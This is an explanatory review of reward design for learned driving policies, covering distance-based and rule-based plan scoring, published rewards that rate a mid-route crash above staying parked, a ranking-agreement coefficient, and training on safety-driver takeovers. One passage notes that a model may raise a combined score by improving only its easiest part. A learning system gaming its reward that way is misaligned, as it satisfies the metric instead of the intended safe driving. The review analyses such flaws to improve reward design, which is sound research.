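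People compared plans only in the evaluation. Five professional annotators saw pairs of plans for 199 scenes, without knowing which model had produced each plan, and chose the plan that better fitted the required style or called a tie. The table compares the original model with two ways of fine-tuning it. Distance errors are averaged over several plans per scene, and lower is better.

| Measure | Original model | Fine-tuned by imitation | Fine-tuned with rewards |
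|---|---|---|---|
| Distance error, aggressive scenes | 1.49 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| Distance error, ordinary scenes | 1.04 | 1.23 | 0.91 |
| At least as good as the original, according to annotators | | 65.3% | 75.2% |

Fine-tuning with rewards did better on all three measures and did not harm ordinary driving. But the last row counts ties as successes, so a model identical to the original would score 100%. A safer reading is that annotators preferred the original model in about 25% of comparisons with the reward-trained version and in 35% with the imitation-trained one. The researchers also chose scenes where the original model clearly departed from the required style, so the figures do not describe typical driving.

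Li, Ren and colleagues asked annotators for judgements because a plan's distance from the human driver's path does not show whether the plan overtakes. A plan that overtakes faster than the human did can have a large distance error and still be what an aggressive driver wants. Yet that distance is the reward used to train the model.

The paper's headline result, a score of almost 94 out of 100 on the driving benchmark NAVSIM, measures how well the plan generator works, not the effect of the takeover data.

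The annotators also judged whether plans fitted a style, which differs from judging whether they were good. In one example, the fine-tuned car moves into the opposite lane to pass vulnerable road users (a category that includes pedestrians and cyclists) while another vehicle approaches. An owner in a hurry may approve of this plan more than the people being passed do.

### Scoring plans without raters

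If the reward is distance from a human's path, a developer needs no raters or style labels, because any recording of human driving will do. Dou (2026), in *FIRE-VLA*, gives each three-second plan a single reward:

reward = 1 / (1 + average squared distance from the human's path)

A plan that is 1 metre off at all six of its positions gets a reward of 0.5, and one that is 2 metres off gets 0.2. The reward is about 0.01 at 10 metres and about 0.001 at 30 metres, so a bad plan and a disastrous one get almost the same reward.

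Dou points out another problem: if all the plans for a scene are poor, ranking them does not show the model what a good plan would look like. In such cases, a frozen copy of the model is given the path the human took, and the model learns from that copy's answers. When the trained model generated four plans per scene, the average error was 1.50 metres, compared with 1.85 for ordinary GRPO. Most of the improvement came from fewer extreme errors. However, the average reward fell from 0.637 to 0.616, so judging by reward alone would have ranked the safer model lower.

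A recorded path can also provide a reward for every step. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) trained a small network at Mercedes-Benz in a simulator that replays recorded traffic. At each step, the reward is higher the closer the car is to the human driver's position at that moment and the better it matches the human's speed. The tolerance for position errors grows with speed. If the car crashes, leaves the road or strays too far from the recorded path, the episode ends with a penalty.

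On a benchmark with traffic that reacts to the car, the network scored 86.5 out of 100, compared with 32.4 when it only copied recorded actions. Practice lets the car learn to recover from its own small errors, which rarely appear in the recordings a pure imitator learns from. The experiment shows that rewards for single steps can work very well when they require no human effort, but it does not compare them with one reward per plan.

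Both methods treat one driver's choice as the right answer. If that driver squeezed past a parked van, a plan that waits behind it gets a low reward, even if waiting was just as reasonable. The recording is also useful only near the original path, because the replayed traffic does not respond, as real traffic would, when the car does something different.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, avoid this dependence by scoring plans with rules. Their system chooses among 16,384 four-second plans, which the researchers obtained by grouping similar stretches of recorded driving. In every training scene, a program scores every plan:

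score = (product of the penalty scores) × (weighted average of the other scores)

The penalties are for collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and ignoring traffic lights. The other scores include progress, comfort, lane keeping and the time left before a possible collision. Because the penalties multiply, a plan that scores 0 for collisions gets 0 overall, however much progress it makes.

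With about 103,000 training scenes, this comes to roughly 1.7 billion scores. At three seconds each, one person would need about 160 years without a break to assign them. The dense scores helped the system beat a strong competitor by 3.8 points on a set of difficult scenes. People still decide which rules count and how much, but only once for all plans.

That decision is hard to get right for unusual scenes. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the rules would punish a car for leaving the road slightly to avoid an emergency. In their survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add that fixed rules often fail to capture whether a lane change looks natural or whether the car gives way at the right time. When a score combines many parts, a model may also raise the total by improving the easiest part.

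### Testing hand-written rewards on whole drives

Rules can also give a reward at every step, which is the traditional approach in reinforcement learning for cars. An engineer might award 1 point for every metre of progress and −100 for a crash. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway would then earn 500 − 100 = 400 points, more than the 0 it would earn by staying parked, even though each rule looks sensible on its own.

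Knox and colleagues closely examined ten published papers for this kind of mistake. Nine gave enough information to calculate the total reward for a drive. In seven of those nine, a drive that crashed halfway to the destination earned more reward than staying parked.

The researchers assumed, without surveying anyone, that any reasonable group of people would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain collision. That assumption is hard to dispute, so the test supports the view that whole drives are easy to judge, but only when one drive is as clearly better than the other as in this pair.

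A higher crash penalty fixes the mistake but doesn't make the car safe. With a penalty of 600 points in the example, a crash halfway earns −100 and a completed drive earns 1,000. Driving then earns the same on average as parking when one drive in 11 succeeds, because 1,000 − 10 × 100 = 0. The penalty would have to be about 100 million points to make parking better whenever the car crashes more than once per 100,000 completed drives.

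Knox and colleagues used this calculation to find the crash rate at which each of nine published rewards makes driving and parking equally good. Even under the strictest reward, driving would be at least as good as parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, so real safety standards do not apply to it.

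A very large penalty could teach an inexperienced car never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest that the developer start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the car improves.

Another common flaw was rewarding a way of driving instead of its result. Of the 19 papers in the wider review, 13 did this, for example by rewarding the car for staying in the centre of its lane or penalising lane changes. Such a penalty can make the car less likely to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may fail with another learning program or on other roads.

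### Measuring agreement with people

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this kind of test into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks several runs, and a program ranks the same runs by their total reward. The coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for opposite rankings.

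In their driving example, a safe drive earns 10 points, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average. By total reward, this car ranks above the parked one, but a person would probably prefer the parked one. The rankings agree on five of the six possible pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

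The two rankings' one disagreement is about whether a car that crashes in one of every ten drives should be on the road. The coefficient weights every pair equally, so it can suggest fairly good agreement even when the rankings disagree on something this important. A developer therefore also needs to check which pairs the rankings order differently.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning to choose between reward functions. They picked the one that led to better behaviour 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. Their average workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 7.

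The task was a grid world in which an agent looks for food and water. A program produced the "expert" ranking of 12 runs, using the same measure of success that later determined which reward function was better. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps people use a perfectly consistent ranking, but not that a real expert could produce one. The participants' time also did not include the time needed to rank the runs. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the idea from tuning rewards by hand to learning them.

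Developers can test rules for short plans in a similar way. *DriveCritic* (2025) presents pairs of plans on which human preferences and a rule-based score often differ. The score, a version of the one used by Li, Chang and colleagues, is often higher for a plan that stays strictly in its lane than for a human driver's path that makes much better progress.

According to *DriveJudge* (2026), the language model GPT-4 first labelled the pairs in this dataset of human preferences, and people then verified the labels. People who check a suggested answer may accept a choice they would not have made themselves.

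### When the safety driver takes over

A safety driver's takeovers, like an operator's corrections to a robot, can identify the ten bad steps in a 20-minute drive without anyone labelling the other 11,990. Developers have used this signal for years. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall and colleagues at the British company Wayve taught a car to follow a lane by rewarding it for the distance it travelled before the safety driver took control. This gave only one number per episode, but the takeover ended the episode, so the mistake was usually near the end. That made credit assignment much easier than with one label for a complete 20-minute drive. The distance doesn't reflect comfort, though, unless the driver takes over because the ride is unpleasant.

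Takeovers also serve as a public measure of progress. California requires companies to report how many miles their test cars drive per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the automated system switches off or the safety driver takes control. Knox and colleagues note that, according to critics, this figure does not account for how difficult the roads were, which software the car was running or how serious the consequences would have been without the takeover.

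Miles per disengagement also depends on the driver. Suppose two people each supervise identical cars for 10,000 miles. A cautious driver takes over 20 times and has no collision, while a relaxed one takes over five times and has one. The relaxed driver's car gets 2,000 miles per disengagement and the cautious driver's gets 500, even though only the relaxed driver's car had a collision. A learner that penalizes every takeover equally would also wrongly rate the relaxed driver's car higher. Knox and colleagues suggest looking at miles per collision as well, since takeovers often prevent collisions.

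Newer systems learn from what the driver does after taking over. *TakeAD* (2025) describes five rounds of training in which an expert takes over from the latest version of the policy. Each round produced about 5,800 to 8,600 samples. The policy first learns to imitate the expert from the original demonstrations and the takeovers from all rounds so far. It then learns from comparisons based only on the newest takeovers, because older ones may show mistakes that the policy no longer makes.

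Yang and colleagues report that the policy scored 61.8 on a simulated driving test before this training and 71.4 afterwards. Both kinds of training use the same takeovers, so the expert does not have to rate anything separately.

Yang and colleagues write that most developers still collect takeovers once and use them for a single stage of training. They recommend that developers repeatedly collect a car's failures, train on them and test the new version in the same difficult situations. They also suggest replacing the single reward for a whole plan with feedback on key moments, such as lane changes, giving way and braking. A plan that brakes too late but then merges well would get a separate judgement for each action, instead of one score that averages the two.
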